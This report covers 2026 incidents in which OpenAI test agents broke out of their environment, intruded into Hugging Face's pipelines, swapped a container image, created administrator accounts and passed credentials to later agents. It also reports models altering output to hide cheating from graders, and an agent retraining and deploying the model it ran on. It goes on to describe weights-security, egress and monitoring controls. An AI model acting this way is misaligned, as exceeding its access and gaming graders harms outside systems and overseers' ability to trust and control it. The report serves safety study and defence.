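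Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised they were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

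OpenAI's monitoring had detected suspicious network activity more than three weeks earlier, on 27 June. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, but the team on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Nobody treated the alert as a sign that the agents were getting out of control.

### What the agents did to software pipelines

The agents interfered with two software pipelines, which makes the incident more relevant here than most break-ins. OpenAI's report doesn't say that they tried to copy their weights or install themselves elsewhere.

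At Hugging Face, they changed code in a private repository, opened a draft pull request and got the repository's automated workflow to run their code. The pull request was closed, and the change did not reach a release or a production system.

An agent replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's research systems with one it had prepared. A container image is a packaged program that machines download and run. The agent made the swap so that the machine it had to attack in its test would run the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the substitute. This case comes closer than the others to an agent misusing an AI company's deployment system, but the image was a way to pass the test and not a copy of the agent.

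Information also outlasted the agents that produced it. The agents left notes for one another in the package service, including credentials and instructions, and later agents found and used them. On 19 July, agents running another internal model came across material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. Cleaning up after such an incident therefore means removing files, accounts and credentials as well as stopping agents. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut down 311 stores the agents had used for messages.

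The evidence on concealment is mixed. In some training and test runs, the models tried to erase or alter their output so that the automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. OpenAI found little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. It says it saw models try to alter records of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors used. The models also wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning, which helps a company that reads the reasoning detect it.

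### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI blames a combination of persistence, impossible tasks and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. This strongly suggests that agents looked for other approaches when they got stuck.

Training probably made this more likely. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by using parts of their environment they weren't supposed to touch, and that this behaviour increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack its developer's systems and those of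 other companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

The agents crossed boundaries to get a better score, with no apparent wish to survive or escape, the motives usually associated with self-exfiltration. An agent willing to cross boundaries for a better score might also start an unauthorised copy of itself if extra copies helped with its task, but this is an inference, and in July the agents found other ways to get help.

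OpenAI says its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness it uses for its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both estimates come from the company whose safeguards failed, and it made them with hindsight. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI says they will publish their findings independently.

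OpenAI's agents had to break out of a test environment that the company ran itself, whereas the models in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) were online by mistake.

### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, examines a less noticeable way for an agent to change what a company runs. It comes from Irregular, the security company that built the test in which Mythos 5 published its PyPI package. In the experiment, one open-weight model powered both an application that translated ordinary requests into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained that application.

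The application initially got every test query wrong. Researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training or replacing the model. The agent worked out that the model was at fault, trained it further and deployed the new version. From then on, both the application and any new session of the coding agent ran on the changed model.

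The agent had legitimate access to everything it needed, including the weights, training tools and the deployment system. Agents were more likely to suggest retraining when they had this access, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models suggested retraining even when nothing in the task or the repository hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

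This is good evidence that an agent can alter its successors while doing ordinary maintenance, but it isn't evidence of an agent spreading or trying to preserve itself, because the new model went where one was already running and retraining was a sensible way to fix the fault. Irregular doesn't describe any attempt to hide the change.

The change could still have consequences that nobody approved. In further demonstrations, a retrained model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source, and retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Every service and agent using that model would inherit such changes. Irregular recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent may modify a model, and evaluating and approving the result before it goes into service. In this experiment, requiring someone else to approve each new model would have given a person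 the chance to stop the replacement.

### Protecting the weights

Companies designed many of their protections to stop human thieves. RAND, an American research organisation, published the most influential study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. It described 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable governments. Its advice included keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Google DeepMind later used RAND's levels in its safety framework to recommend how much security models with particular capabilities should have.

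The same measures can restrict an agent if they apply to automated accounts as well as employees. In an effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk, alongside theft by outsiders.

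Requiring approval from two people means that no single account can release or copy the weights alone. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stricter security standard included such a rule for access to weights. As with code review, the rule restrains an agent only if the agent can't supply either approval itself. Anthropic also has automated systems review changes to infrastructure code before they are merged, which helps but doesn't replace a person's decision.

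### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. With a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte of outgoing data a day, copying 244 gigabytes of weights out of a system would take about eight months. The company can set a much lower limit than it could for a busy website, because a machine that holds weights rarely needs to send much data to the outside world.

Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Since July, OpenAI has been restricting its research systems to a short list of approved destinations, and it prohibits high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It also watches for unusually large transfers. It enforces the restrictions at several independent layers, which matters because in July the agents' isolation depended too heavily on one supporting service.

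Limits on outgoing data do little about a copy of a model that stays on the company's own systems. To guard against such copies, companies need controls over who can start a model and records of what is running.

### Logs and lists of running models

Both companies have expanded their monitoring of agents. Anthropic now reviews most internal use of its advanced agents after the fact. For the most autonomous agents, it also uses isolated environments or programs that can block an action before it happens. Blocking is more important when weights might leave the company, because a later review can still find an unauthorised copy that stays inside it.

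OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the team on call on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test.

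A company also needs an accurate record of which versions of its models exist, where they are running and who authorised them. During OpenAI's response in July, staff had reported by the 23rd that all jobs using the research model's family were shut down and that its weights were locked, but six days later they found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. Nothing suggests that an agent had started or hidden it. OpenAI has since moved the family's weights to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys.

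An unauthorised copy would have to run on chips that the company owns or rents. The company can therefore check for one directly by comparing its list of approved jobs with what is running on those chips, without having to understand the model's goals.
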